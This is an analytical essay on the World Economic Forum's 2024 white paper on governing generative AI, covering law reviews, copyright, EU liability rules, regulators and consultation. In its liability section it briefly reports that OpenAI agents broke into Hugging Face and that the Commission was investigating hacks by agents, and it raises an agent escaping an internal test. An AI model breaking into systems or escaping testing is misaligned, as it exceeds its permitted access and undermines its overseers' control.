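# The World Economic Forum's 2024 white paper "Governance in the Age of Generative AI: A 360° Approach for Resilient Policy and ..."

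## How the paper came to be written, 2023–2024

*Governance in the Age of Generative AI* is a 36-page white paper of advice for governments on generative AI, meaning AI systems that produce text, images, sound, code or other content from patterns in their training data. The World Economic Forum published it with Accenture, a consulting firm, on 8 October 2024. It came out of the AI Governance Alliance, a group of companies, governments, academics and civil society organizations that the Forum set up in June 2023. The subtitle, *A 360° Approach for Resilient Policy and Regulation*, refers to a three-part framework of using existing law, involving the whole of society, and preparing for change.

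The Forum is a non-profit organization based near Geneva, best known for its annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. It also runs thematic centres that publish reports and policy frameworks, according to Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum* profile. It has no power to make law, so governments can adopt all, part or none of this paper. In a disclaimer, the Forum describes the findings as the result of a collaborative process that it facilitated and endorsed, but adds that they may not represent its own views or those of all its members.

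### Pressure on governments after 2022

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people were using it. Most of the privacy, copyright, product safety and competition law that applied to it was older than the technology. Generative AI strained several of these areas of law at once, because developers trained their models on personal and copyrighted material and because one general model could be used in a bank, a school or a hospital without anyone having set its purpose beforehand. Governments also had reasons not to regulate too strictly. Goldman Sachs had estimated that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years, a figure cited at the start of the World Economic Forum's *Generative AI Governance* (2024), the Alliance's first paper on regulation (the January 2024 briefing paper from here on).

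Efforts to govern AI moved quickly in June 2023. On 7 June the British government announced plans for a global summit on AI safety, the World Economic Forum (2023) noted in a roundup of AI news. The following week the UN secretary-general backed a proposal by some AI executives for an international watchdog, according to iTnews' *World Economic Forum launches AI Governance Alliance*. On 14 June the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act, the European Union's planned general law on AI. The Parliament wanted to ban AI for biometric surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing, and to make systems like ChatGPT disclose AI-generated content, as the Forum reported in *Europe introduces first-ever AI rules* (2023).

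The Forum launched the Alliance the next day. In *We must come together to ensure an AI future* (2023), it argued that existing efforts at the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20, and in individual countries, were promising but not enough on their own, and that public and private bodies needed to work together across borders because the technology was moving so fast. The World Economic Forum (2023) included four endorsements in its launch release, from executives at Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM, all of which build generative AI.

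### The Alliance's three tracks

From the start, the Alliance divided its work into three tracks. One covered safe systems and technologies, the technical side of building models. Another covered how organizations use AI. The Forum first called this track "sustainable applications and transformation" and by early 2024 had replaced "sustainable" with "responsible". The third, Resilient Governance and Regulation, covered law and policy and later produced the October paper. The Technical University of Munich noted in *Prof. Gasser is part of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance* that IBM and Accenture served the Alliance as "knowledge partners".

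In November 2023 the Forum gathered more than 200 leaders in San Francisco for a summit on AI governance, where participants called for a robust international framework, according to its release *Global Leaders Advance Responsible AI Development at Governance Summit* (2023). On 18 January 2024 the Alliance published its first results in three briefing papers, one for each track. The Forum presented them in *AI Governance Alliance Calls for Inclusive Access to Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

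### The January 2024 briefing paper

In its briefing paper, the governance track compared national responses by instrument and by approach. The comparison by instrument separated countries that rely on existing laws and authorities from those that create new ones. For the comparison by approach, the World Economic Forum distinguished four types and gave an example of each.

| Approach | What the regulator does | Main attraction | Main difficulty | Example |
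|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based | Classifies AI systems by the harm they could cause and sets priorities accordingly | Burdens stay in proportion to risk | Risk assessment is complex and may keep new firms out of high-risk areas | EU: AI Act (provisional agreement, 2023) |
| Rules-based | Lays out detailed requirements | Consistent enforcement is possible | Rigid rules can raise the cost of compliance | China: Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) |
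| Principles-based | Sets general principles and leaves the details to organizations | Adapts to new developments | Organizations may read the principles differently, and bad actors may abuse the latitude | Canada: Voluntary Code of Conduct (2023) |
| Outcomes-based | Names measurable results without prescribing how to reach them | Flexible, and compliance can be cheap | The outcomes can be vague and accountability diffuse | Japan: Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles (2022) |

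"Governance in the Age of Generative AI" suggests that a government might combine these approaches, using a risk-based approach for predictable risks and an outcomes-based approach for unpredictable ones. The EU's law is a hybrid of this kind, since it sorts uses of AI by risk but also imposes specific obligations on the large general-purpose models underneath them.

The typology has another problem, which the white paper does not mention. The European and Chinese examples are binding law, while the Canadian and Japanese ones are voluntary guidance. So when the comparison lists impractical enforcement as a drawback of principles, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the principles themselves or their lack of legal force. Principles can be legally binding. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, rests on broad principles such as collecting no more data than necessary, and regulators can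 fine companies heavily for breaking them. The four types are a useful vocabulary, but I doubt anyone could choose between them from the table alone.

The briefing paper also laid out two debates, giving arguments on each side and taking neither.

The first concerned time. Some researchers argue that policy should start with the long-term danger that humans irreversibly lose control of advanced autonomous AI; the authors cited the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit whose 2023 statement compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. On this view, dealing with the largest question first would help to make AI trustworthy and might even prevent overregulation elsewhere. Critics reply that such risks are speculative and draw money and regulators' attention away from harms that scientists can already study, many of which fall hardest on marginalized people. They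 add that tackling known harms will also help with hypothetical ones. That last claim carries much of the disagreement. If the safeguards against today's biased or careless systems would also restrain a far more capable system, then little is lost by starting with the present. If the dangers are different in kind, a government could do well on every current harm and still be unprepared. (The October paper did lean one way on this, warning against putting long-term risks ahead of present harms.)

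The other debate was about access to models. A developer can publish a model openly, so that others can download, study and modify it, or keep it closed and let people use it only through the developer's own service. Advocates of openness say that it spreads the benefits of AI, stimulates competition and lets outside researchers find flaws, including biases against marginalized groups. Advocates of closed models say that open models are easier to misuse and harder to repair, because a developer can fix a vulnerability in a closed model for everybody but cannot reach copies of an open model on other people's machines. The drawback of closed models is that knowledge and power are concentrated in a few well-funded organizations, on which everyone else depends. "Governance in the Age of Generative AI" treated access as a spectrum, with intermediate arrangements between open and closed.

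Citing a 2023 study of 193 countries, the briefing paper reported that 114 had no national AI strategy, almost all of them in the Global South. A comparison of approaches is of limited use to a government that has not yet begun and may lack the money and technical staff to do so. The paper said its findings would serve as a basis for future work by the Forum and the Alliance.

### From comparing countries to advising governments

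The EU's AI Act was still a provisional agreement in January 2024. It entered into force on 1 August, although its first prohibitions would not apply until February 2025. In the foreword to the October paper, Arnab Chakraborty of Accenture and Cathy Li of the Forum called the Act a precedent for comprehensive regulation and listed the United States, Canada, Brazil, the African Union, Japan and China as still developing their own approaches. This understates China's regulation, since the January paper had already recorded that China enacted rules on generative AI in 2023. A later passage in the October paper understates it further by describing AI-specific regulation outside the EU as "voluntary or pending".

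The October paper differs from the January paper mainly in recommending what governments should do rather than describing what they were doing. Seven of its ten tables have a column headed "Considerations for policy-makers". It does not use the January paper's four-way typology, and it gives no advice on whether to write a risk-based law or a set of principles, because its recommendations are meant to work under either.

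The recommendations fall under three pillars. The first, "Harness past", is for governments to check their existing laws for gaps and conflicts, settle who in the AI supply chain is responsible for which harm, and see whether existing regulators can cope before creating new ones. "Build present" is based on the premise that governments cannot do the job alone. It covers incentives for industry, support for academia and civil society, knowledge sharing between them, and governments' own use of AI. "Plan future" covers training and hiring in government, monitoring of new capabilities, exercises that prepare for several possible futures, regulation that can change quickly, and international cooperation. "Governance in the Age of Generative AI" anticipates that implementation will differ between countries, depending on factors such as national AI strategy, the maturity of the local AI sector,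 geopolitics and social norms. That is sensible for a paper with a worldwide audience, but it leaves much of the hard work to readers, who must decide which recommendations come first when money is short.

### Who wrote it, and on what evidence

The paper has three lead authors. Rafi Lazerson and Manal Siddiqui worked on responsible AI at Accenture and were project fellows at the Alliance, and Karla Yee Amezaga led work on data policy and AI at the Forum. The governance track's working group, which had over 110 members, commented on the drafts. Its members included officials from Singapore, Canada and the European Commission, many company representatives, the legal scholar Anu Bradford and the AI critic Gary Marcus. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was also a member, so at least one prominent figure from the long-term side of the January debate had a chance to comment.

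According to the World Economic Forum, *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* is based on "numerous interviews, discussions, workshops and research". The paper does not give the number of interviews or the questions asked, or attribute particular recommendations to particular contributors. According to a note and the disclaimer at the front, the opinions may not reflect those of the people and organizations involved, so the list of contributors does not prove that those named agreed with the paper.

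"Governance in the Age of Generative AI" also includes no survey or policy evaluation of its own. Its evidence consists of published sources, cited in more than 80 endnotes, and examples of governments that have tried similar measures. The examples show that a measure is possible, which matters to an official who has to defend it, but they seldom show that it worked. For instance, the paper says that various governments have "successfully" adopted strategic foresight, the practice of planning for several futures, and names Finland and the United Arab Emirates, but it doesn't measure whether their decisions improved as a result. I would read the paper as organized expert advice and weigh each recommendation by the reasons and cases given for it.

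### What became of the Alliance

The AI Governance Alliance is now called the AI Global Alliance and is part of the Forum's Centre for AI Excellence. The timeline on the Forum's page *About the AI Global Alliance* uses the new name even for the June 2023 launch, and it includes the October 2024 paper.

The Forum seems to have changed the name without much ceremony. Its report *AI Agents in Action* came out under the old name on 27 November 2025, and *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* came out under the new one on 20 January 2026, so the change probably happened between those dates.

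The Alliance's work has also broadened. In 2023 governance was one of three tracks. The Forum now lists seven workstreams on the Alliance's home page, *AI Global Alliance*, among them industrial transformation, energy, national competitiveness and "AI-first enterprises". The governance track is now called "Resilient AI Governance and Regulation".

That group has produced one direct successor to the 360° framework. In the World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation*, a playbook published in September 2025 and again made with Accenture, Chakraborty and Li state that it builds on the October 2024 paper. Unlike the 2024 paper, the playbook is mainly for organizations putting responsible AI into practice. Each of its nine "plays" includes a list of actions for governments, some of which carry over from 2024, such as tax incentives, grants and preferential procurement for companies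 with good safeguards. The playbook also has survey data, which the 2024 paper lacked. Accenture and Stanford University studied 1,500 companies and placed 81% of them in the two earliest of four stages of responsible AI and fewer than 1% in the last. The survey measures what companies do and does not show whether any of the policies recommended to governments in 2024 had an effect.

Other recent reports came from other parts of the Alliance. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for organizations deploying AI systems that act on their behalf, came from the track on safe systems and is presented as the third in a series, after two earlier papers on agents. Most of the newer titles in the Alliance's catalogue, *Our Reports*, which runs to June 2026, concern business adoption, infrastructure and competitiveness. The catalogue contains no revised edition of the 360°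 framework, so the October 2024 version is still the Forum's latest edition of that advice to governments.

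## Using existing law before writing new law

The first pillar, "Harness past", includes a four-step review of existing law: examining the laws, resolving conflicts between them, allocating responsibility and checking enforcement. The World Economic Forum recommends doing this before creating AI laws or authorities, but does not rule them out. It accepts that generative AI may need its own rules and expects the review to show where. It also wants governments to use the review to look for rules they could drop to carry out a national AI strategy, within the limits set by international human rights law.

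### Four areas of law

The authors go through four areas in which generative AI complicates existing law, and list responses that regulators were considering in 2024.

One difficulty in data protection is that web crawlers, the programs that copy web pages for training data, collect names, addresses and old forum posts whether or not the developer wants them. Regulators were considering tools that detect and remove personal information, and clearer terms of service for websites. Removal works best before training, because a model can memorize parts of its training data and reproduce them later, and a developer cannot delete a record from a trained model as it could from a database.

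Consumer protection and product liability are the second area. A court deciding whether a product is defective usually considers what the product is for, but a general model has no specific purpose until somebody builds it into a service. "Governance in the Age of Generative AI" suggests combining the usual tests of fault and defectiveness with new methods designed for generative AI, but does not describe those methods.

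In competition law, the worry is that a dominant firm could use agreements with AI developers to shut out rivals, for example by tying up computing power or data. The white paper lists market studies and reviews of the agreements themselves as possible responses. This proposal is modest but useful, since a competition authority can often start a market study under its existing powers.

The remaining area, copyright, was the one where governments faced the most obvious demand for a decision.

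### Training on copyrighted work

Text and data mining is the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns. Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Switzerland and the EU added exceptions for it to their copyright laws before ChatGPT appeared. It is less clear whether such exceptions cover training a system that can then produce competing works. The World Economic Forum does not say what the answer should be, but it asks governments to settle the question, either by confirming that an exception applies or by deciding whether training counts as "fair use" or "fair dealing", two defences against a claim of infringement.

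Supporters of licensing argue that scraping work without paying for it is unlawful copying and reduces competition. Developers reply that compulsory payment would hold back their models, put off investors and reduce competition. Writers and artists are worried about competing with machines trained on their own work, while developers are worried about competition between models, which licence fees could limit to the richest firms. Arrangements that let creators opt in or out fall between these positions, though the white paper acknowledges that they would not remove every legal problem.

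"Governance in the Age of Generative AI" called a single ruling for all AI training doubtful and suggested that judges might look at each product and at how closely its output resembled the training data. The first US rulings roughly fit that prediction, though they came from trial courts, whose decisions do not bind other courts. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing, non-generative search tool. In June, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, mainly because the writers who sued had brought too little evidence of harm to the market for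 their books. He added that training without permission would often be unlawful.

Britain tried to settle the matter by changing the law. Its exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a wider one, which would let developers train on any work they had lawful access to unless the rights holder opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers objected strongly, and the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025 only required ministers to report on the options. The government had not changed the exception by the end of that year. A legal review can establish that the law on training is unclear, but the British argument was about whether developers should pay creators, which a review cannot settle.

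### When two laws conflict

The second step deals with laws that make sense separately but conflict when a company has to obey both. The authors distinguish horizontal regulation, which applies across all industries, from vertical regulation, which applies to one sector, and give an example from banking. The case below extends that example and is invented.

Suppose a bank uses generative AI to check new customers. One firm developed the underlying model, and a second fine-tuned it, training it further on narrower data so that it could compare identity documents with sanctions lists and news reports. Know-your-client rules, which exist to prevent money laundering, require the bank to investigate its customers thoroughly, but data protection law requires data minimization, which means collecting no more personal data than the bank needs for a stated purpose. The system will probably make fewer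 mistakes if the bank also gives it old addresses, relatives' names and press cuttings, so the bank's compliance officer will want to collect more data and its privacy officer less.

In Europe the conflict is narrower than it seems. The GDPR allows a company to process the data that a legal obligation requires, and what counts as necessary depends on the purpose, so the bank may collect whatever the money-laundering rules demand. But those rules leave banks to judge how much to investigate each customer, and a nervous bank will investigate more. A separate problem arises if the second firm wants to keep the customer files to improve its product, because it would no longer be using them to prevent money laundering.

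The World Economic Forum tells regulators to address such tensions but gives no method for doing so. Its closest suggestion, in the discussion of privacy, is that sector rules, such as those for financial services, include guidance on the purposes for which data may be used. For this bank, that could mean a joint statement from the financial and data protection regulators on which data a customer check may use and how long anyone may keep it.

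### Who answers for an error

Suppose the system confuses a new customer with someone on a sanctions list who has a similar name, and the bank refuses to open an account. The fault could lie in several places. The original model may be bad at handling names transliterated from Arabic, or the second firm may have used too few such names in fine-tuning. The bank may have set the system to flag weak matches and then told its staff not to check them.

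For cases like this, the white paper recommends general guidance that gives companies a rough idea of their responsibilities but leaves room to decide the details case by case. It also mentions that some jurisdictions were considering whether to require companies to identify the points at which responsibility passes from one to the next. Four of the paper's other considerations apply directly to the bank.

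| Consideration | What it involves | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Weighing each company's control, influence, resources and ability to put the harm right | The bank controls the decision and can reverse it. The second firm controls the fine-tuning. The developer controls the original model. |
| Documentation | Encouraging companies to disclose weaknesses up and down the supply chain | The developer warns the second firm about transliterated names, and the second firm warns the bank. |
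| Traceability | Being able to trace an output to its origins, while protecting trade secrets and personal data | Logs show which document, list entry and version of the model produced the match. |
| Certification | Possibly using third parties to verify what companies can do | An independent tester measures the rate of false matches before the bank buys the system. |

In this case the bank should be responsible to the customer, since it made the decision and can correct it fastest. If the documents show that the second firm knew about the weakness and did not disclose it, the bank should be able to recover its costs from that firm. The developer would be responsible only if it had hidden the problem. Nobody could establish any of this without documents and logs, so those two measures probably matter more than the others.

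Proportionality is hard to apply because the developer may have by far the most money and the least control over what the bank does, and the authors do not say whether money or control should count for more. Contracts may also decide who is responsible before a regulator considers the question. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organizations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are badly placed to identify risks. A small lender may have to accept terms that a large bank can negotiate.

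### Liability law since 2024

When the white paper came out, the EU was working on two laws relevant to this problem. It later finished one and abandoned the other.

The EU did finish revising its product liability law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The law imposes liability without fault, so an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. An injured person can claim against the maker of the product, the maker of a defective component, a company that puts its own name on the product, or a company that substantially modifies it. Those liable could include the model developer, the fine-tuning firm and, if it branded the system as its own, the bank.

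The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim about an AI system whose workings are opaque. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that its product was defective if the company fails to comply. Where technical complexity would still make proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. A claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. These provisions cover much of what the Forum asked for under traceability and disclosure.

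They would not help the bank's customer. The European Parliament and Council limited the directive to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not create liability by themselves. A person wrongly refused an account would have to rely on data protection law, a contract or national liability law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives an example of the same gap, in which JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for injuries to people but not for lost money.

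The abandoned AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for fault-based claims, might have helped. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have reduced the evidence claimants needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation under certain conditions. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) recounts. The formal notice appeared in October.

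Opponents of the directive had respectable reasons. One committee of the European Parliament thought it premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that it would have led to different rules in different member states, as IPWatchdog reported in *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The German legislator Axel Voss worried about overlap with the product liability rules but still wanted to go ahead because he saw enough "loopholes" in them, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Those rules don't cover the bank's customer, for example.

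The argument returned in October 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face that summer. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a law that also covered testing and development. That would fill a second gap, because the product liability directive applies only once a company has put a product on the market or into service, so it may not cover an agent that escapes from an internal test.

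The product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and many countries were behind in writing it into national law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), in the summer three of the 27 member states had finished, twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had shown no public progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) notes that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so people in the slower countries may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

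### One AI agency or many regulators

The last step of the review concerns enforcement. The World Economic Forum would start with existing regulators because they know their sectors and can turn general principles into specific rules. The bank already answers to a financial regulator and a data protection authority, and both understand customer checks better than a new AI agency would.

Supporters of a central agency argue that highly capable foundation models, the general models that other companies build on, require one. If each regulator looks only at its own sector, nobody is clearly in charge of a model that banks, schools and hospitals all use. Opponents think a central agency would be less effective across so many different uses and more open to regulatory capture, meaning that it might come to serve the firms it regulates. Many would prefer a council that coordinates and advises existing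 regulators, and that would need less money than an agency with enforcement powers. The capture argument seems the weaker part of their case, because existing regulators, such as those in finance, also spend a great deal of time with the firms they regulate.

The white paper gives examples of different ways to organize AI oversight. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the authorities for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications. Singapore's data protection commission is part of a larger authority that also promotes economic development, so it weighs innovation along with trust. The EU placed its AI Office inside the Commission, partly to make better use of a small staff. To enforce the AI Act nationally, Spain set up a central authority, while France was expected to use existing bodies such as its data protection regulator. The white paper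 suggests that countries with a data protection authority tend to give it responsibility for AI, but Spain created a new body even though it has long had such an authority.

The EU has since centralised supervision further. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, in July 2026 it expanded the AI Office's powers to cover certain AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. In the bank's case, the office could supervise the developer's model, but national authorities would have to supervise the second firm's tool. This division is reasonable if the office and the national authorities share information.

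In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that no single body coordinates AI regulation. The regulators' cooperation forum has only four members, and the equality regulator is not one of them. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, says he wants one AI regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules.

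### Acting early and acting late

The main objection to putting existing law first is that governments can keep reviewing it and never legislate. They can always find another regulator to consult, and harm continues in the meantime. Britain is the best test of this objection because it has relied on existing law and regulators instead of a general AI statute.

Two parliamentary committees judged that approach inadequate in autumn 2026. The human rights committee, after ten sessions of oral evidence, called the law "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI bill. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. One was inadequate liability and redress, but most of the others concern what developers do before they sell their products. For instance, the government has no statutory right to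 examine a model before release and no power to halt its deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation to test models.

Ministers have moved slightly away from relying on existing law. In September a government spokesperson warned against assuming that the existing framework "will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In October the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). But its formal reply to the human rights committee, on 20 November, stressed the role of existing regulators. Ten days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that agreement on international principles should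 come before an AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes for that agreement at a G20 summit in November 2027, and there is no timetable for the bill.

The reply to the objection is that new law can duplicate or contradict existing law, and the EU is the test case. The European Commission argues in *AI Act* that existing legislation gives some protection but is "insufficient" for the specific challenges of AI. So the EU legislated early, then had to amend the law before its largest part, the duties on high-risk systems, applied. Those duties were due on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that took effect six days earlier moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The bank would have sixteen more months to comply if it used its system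 to score loan applicants, which the Commission lists as a high-risk use.

Legislators delayed the duties because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. They also removed overlapping safety rules for machinery, and White & Case note that the Commission can now limit the Act where a sector's own law has equivalent requirements for AI. A more careful review of sector law might have caught some of that overlap before 2024, but it would not have solved the lack of standards.

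In December 2026, neither the EU nor Britain was enforcing general duties on high-risk AI. The EU had still achieved more by legislating early. Its first prohibitions were in force, and an office was supervising the developers of general-purpose models. Stanciuc reported that by October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents.

The Forum's advice to review existing law first suits the bank, where several laws already apply and the main task is to make them fit together. It works less well for developers of the most capable models, because laws about particular uses give a government little control over training and testing. The Forum also sets no time limit for the review. A government could answer much of the objection by setting one, and by legislating immediately where it already knows that no existing law applies.

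## Sharing the work of governance across society

Even a government that reviews its laws quickly will lack much of the knowledge it needs. Developers know how their models behave, campaign groups hear from the people those models harm, and universities can study both the models and the harms without a commercial interest. In the second pillar, "Build present", the World Economic Forum advises governments to use money, data and consultation as well as rules, because knowledge is spread across these groups and because generative AI has varied effects and keeps gaining capabilities.

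It is hard to disagree that governments need help, but how far they should rely on the companies they regulate is less clear. "Governance in the Age of Generative AI" accepts that commercial aims may not match the public interest.

### Paying companies to act early

For industry, the main idea is to reward good practice before any law requires it. Governments could offer tax incentives, grants or subsidies for research, hiring and training, and might adjust tax rates to favour AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them. When they buy AI systems, they could prefer suppliers with demonstrable "responsible AI metrics", and they could open public datasets to developers on similar terms. "Governance in the Age of Generative AI" also suggests considering a requirement that organizations spend a fixed percentage of their research budget on responsible AI.

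Most of these measures work only if someone can measure responsibility. A tax office, for example, would have to distinguish a careful developer from one that has merely written a policy. "Governance in the Age of Generative AI" points to certification and to technical standards such as ISO 42001, but ISO 42001 covers how an organization manages AI, so a certified company can still sell a biased model. Procurement looks more promising than tax relief, which usually rewards spending regardless of what it achieves. A government buyer can write tests into the contract and refuse a system that fails them.

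Clearer policy would also help, because investors hesitate to pay for safeguards when they can't tell how governments will enforce the rules. The World Economic Forum cites Singapore's data protection commission, which published guidelines on how existing data law applies to AI systems that make recommendations or decisions, including when exceptions apply.

Small firms need different help from large ones. A large company has trouble applying one policy across many divisions and countries, and worries about rivals that spend less on safeguards. A small company may have nobody to work on governance, and the available frameworks may not fit a business of its size. Start-ups short of capital often put product development ahead of risk assessment. *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* recommends giving small firms training, advice and a say in drafting national frameworks, and teaching responsible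 AI in start-up accelerators.

"Governance in the Age of Generative AI" also recommends certification, which could help a small firm prove itself to investors. But combined with preferential procurement, certification could hurt small firms, because an audit takes a far larger share of a ten-person company's revenue than of Microsoft's. A government that favours certified suppliers should probably subsidize the certificate or accept a simpler one for low-risk products.

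### Universities

Leading AI research has moved from universities to companies, largely because it now needs computing power and data that few universities can afford. "Governance in the Age of Generative AI" predicts that this will reduce independent research on ethics, safety and oversight, and leave fewer people trained to do it. It recommends that governments give researchers computing power and data, clarify the rules for using public-sector data, pay for courses and close the pay gap with industry.

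Closing the pay gap is the least realistic proposal. Few governments could match what AI companies pay their best researchers, and one that tried would have to justify the higher salaries to every other university department. Shared computing facilities are more practical, since many research groups can use the same machines. "Governance in the Age of Generative AI" also proposes grants for work on problems such as bias and hallucination (a model's confident false statements) that does not require intense competition. Some grants could require researchers from several disciplines to work together, to offset academic journals' tendency to favor work within a single field.

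### Civil society and children

Civil society organizations (CSOs) can tell governments things that developers and officials are likely to miss. For example, a labour group may know which skills displaced workers lack, and an election monitor may see a false video spreading in a language that few moderators understand. But many CSOs can't afford the tools to examine AI systems, and officials often consult them only after making the main decisions.

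The World Economic Forum recommends giving civil society organizations (CSOs) tools, training and funding for independent impact assessments. It singles out tools that detect AI-generated material in minority languages and in compressed media, such as videos that a messaging app has shrunk. It also recommends that governments standardize company reporting, make it easier for CSOs to obtain the data that laws like the EU's Digital Services Act already require companies to disclose, and include CSOs in task forces and institutes from the start.

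That last recommendation costs little and may matter most, because a group that joins late can only comment on questions that others have chosen. Funding is more difficult because the white paper gives CSOs the role of holding governments as well as companies to account, but does not discuss how they can stay independent of a government that funds them. Multi-year grants from a body outside the ministry concerned would reduce this problem.

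"Governance in the Age of Generative AI" argues that children are among the people most affected by generative AI and have the least power over it. They cannot vote, and they have little money or ability to organize. The dangers include AI-generated sexual abuse material and biased systems that harm marginalized children most. The paper recommends that governments and developers involve children, parents and local communities throughout a project, directly and through specialist civil society organizations, and show publicly what they did with the advice.

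"Governance in the Age of Generative AI" cites a 2024 study to support its concern that chatbots and smart toys may affect children's cognitive functioning, though the study is about students' use of chatbots for assessed work. The argument for consulting children doesn't depend on that claim, but a regulator considering limits on smart toys would need better research.

### Governments as users of AI

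Governments also buy and use AI, and "Governance in the Age of Generative AI" calls on them to set an example. It cites internal policies in Australia and the United States, although the Trump administration replaced the American one in April 2025. It also cites the City Algorithm Register, a public list where residents of several European cities can look up the algorithms their city uses in public services. The source given for the register is an announcement that nine cities had set a common standard for such registers.

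According to the World Economic Forum, the registers enhance public oversight. They at least make it possible, since nobody can challenge an algorithm without knowing it exists. Whether they improve decisions depends on how complete the entries are and whether residents can get the city to fix problems they find. The white paper gives no evidence on either point.

### Six conditions for useful consultation

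The authors name six conditions that make consultation work, and give a likely problem and some remedies for each.

| Condition | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | Companies fear that sharing models will reveal trade secrets or expose them to lawsuits | Offer safe harbour (legal protection for those who share) and discretion; have all participants share insights, without privileged access for any |
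| Communicative | CSOs, companies and officials have different expertise, and CSOs often think about rights where companies think about risks | Use professional facilitators, support participants, and put rights protections into risk-based frameworks |
| Representative | Broad participation is hard to organize and its results are hard to synthesize | Combine written submissions with smaller meetings, and leave ample time to review the input |
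| Independent | The public may suspect regulatory capture or undue influence on boards and research partnerships | Set term limits for board members and require disclosure of industry's part in research |
| Consistent | After sporadic meetings, CSOs and academics fall behind on technology, and everyone outside government falls behind on policy | Agree how often to meet and coordinate several channels |
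| Transparent | Participants and the public may suspect that some groups have more influence | Balance the sectors, explain how officials review feedback, and strengthen whistleblower protection |

Some of these conditions conflict. Discretion makes companies more willing to talk, but also makes it harder for the public to see who influenced a decision. A government could keep technical details confidential while publishing who took part, what they asked for and what changed as a result.

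### The Forum's own consultation

The white paper is itself the product of a consultation, so the same conditions apply to it. The working group's list has 106 names, fewer than the "over 110" in the foreword. The count below groups members by the affiliation printed beside each name, treating a trade association as business and UN bodies and INTERPOL as government.

| Sector | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
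| Business | 48 | 45% |
| Universities and research institutes | 20 | 19% |
| Governments, EU institutions and intergovernmental bodies | 20 | 19% |
| Non-profits and think tanks | 18 | 17% |

Business had the largest group on the list but not a majority. The AI developers include Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Cohere and Tencent, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The list also has two organizations that work on the dangers of advanced AI, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research. It includes nobody from the US, British or Chinese governments and no trade union or environmental group, although "Governance in the Age of Generative AI" recommends consulting labour and environmental groups. The only African institution is a Rwandan centre that belongs to the Forum's own network.

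The result on representation is mixed. On independence, the World Economic Forum did well to print every member's employer and to put Accenture's name on the cover. It did worse on transparency, because it published neither the members' comments nor an account of how they were handled. Without those, outsiders can't tell whether any company or CSO on the list influenced the text.

Accenture's position deserves more attention than the member count, because the company sells advice on responsible AI and employed two of the three lead authors. It reported about $3 billion in new generative AI bookings for the financial year ending in August 2024. Certification, training and implementation guidance would create business for consulting firms, including EY and PwC, which also had people in the working group. The advice may still be right, and people who do this work know its practical problems.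 But the disclaimer at the front does not mention the commercial interest, which falls short of the disclosure the paper recommends for research partnerships.

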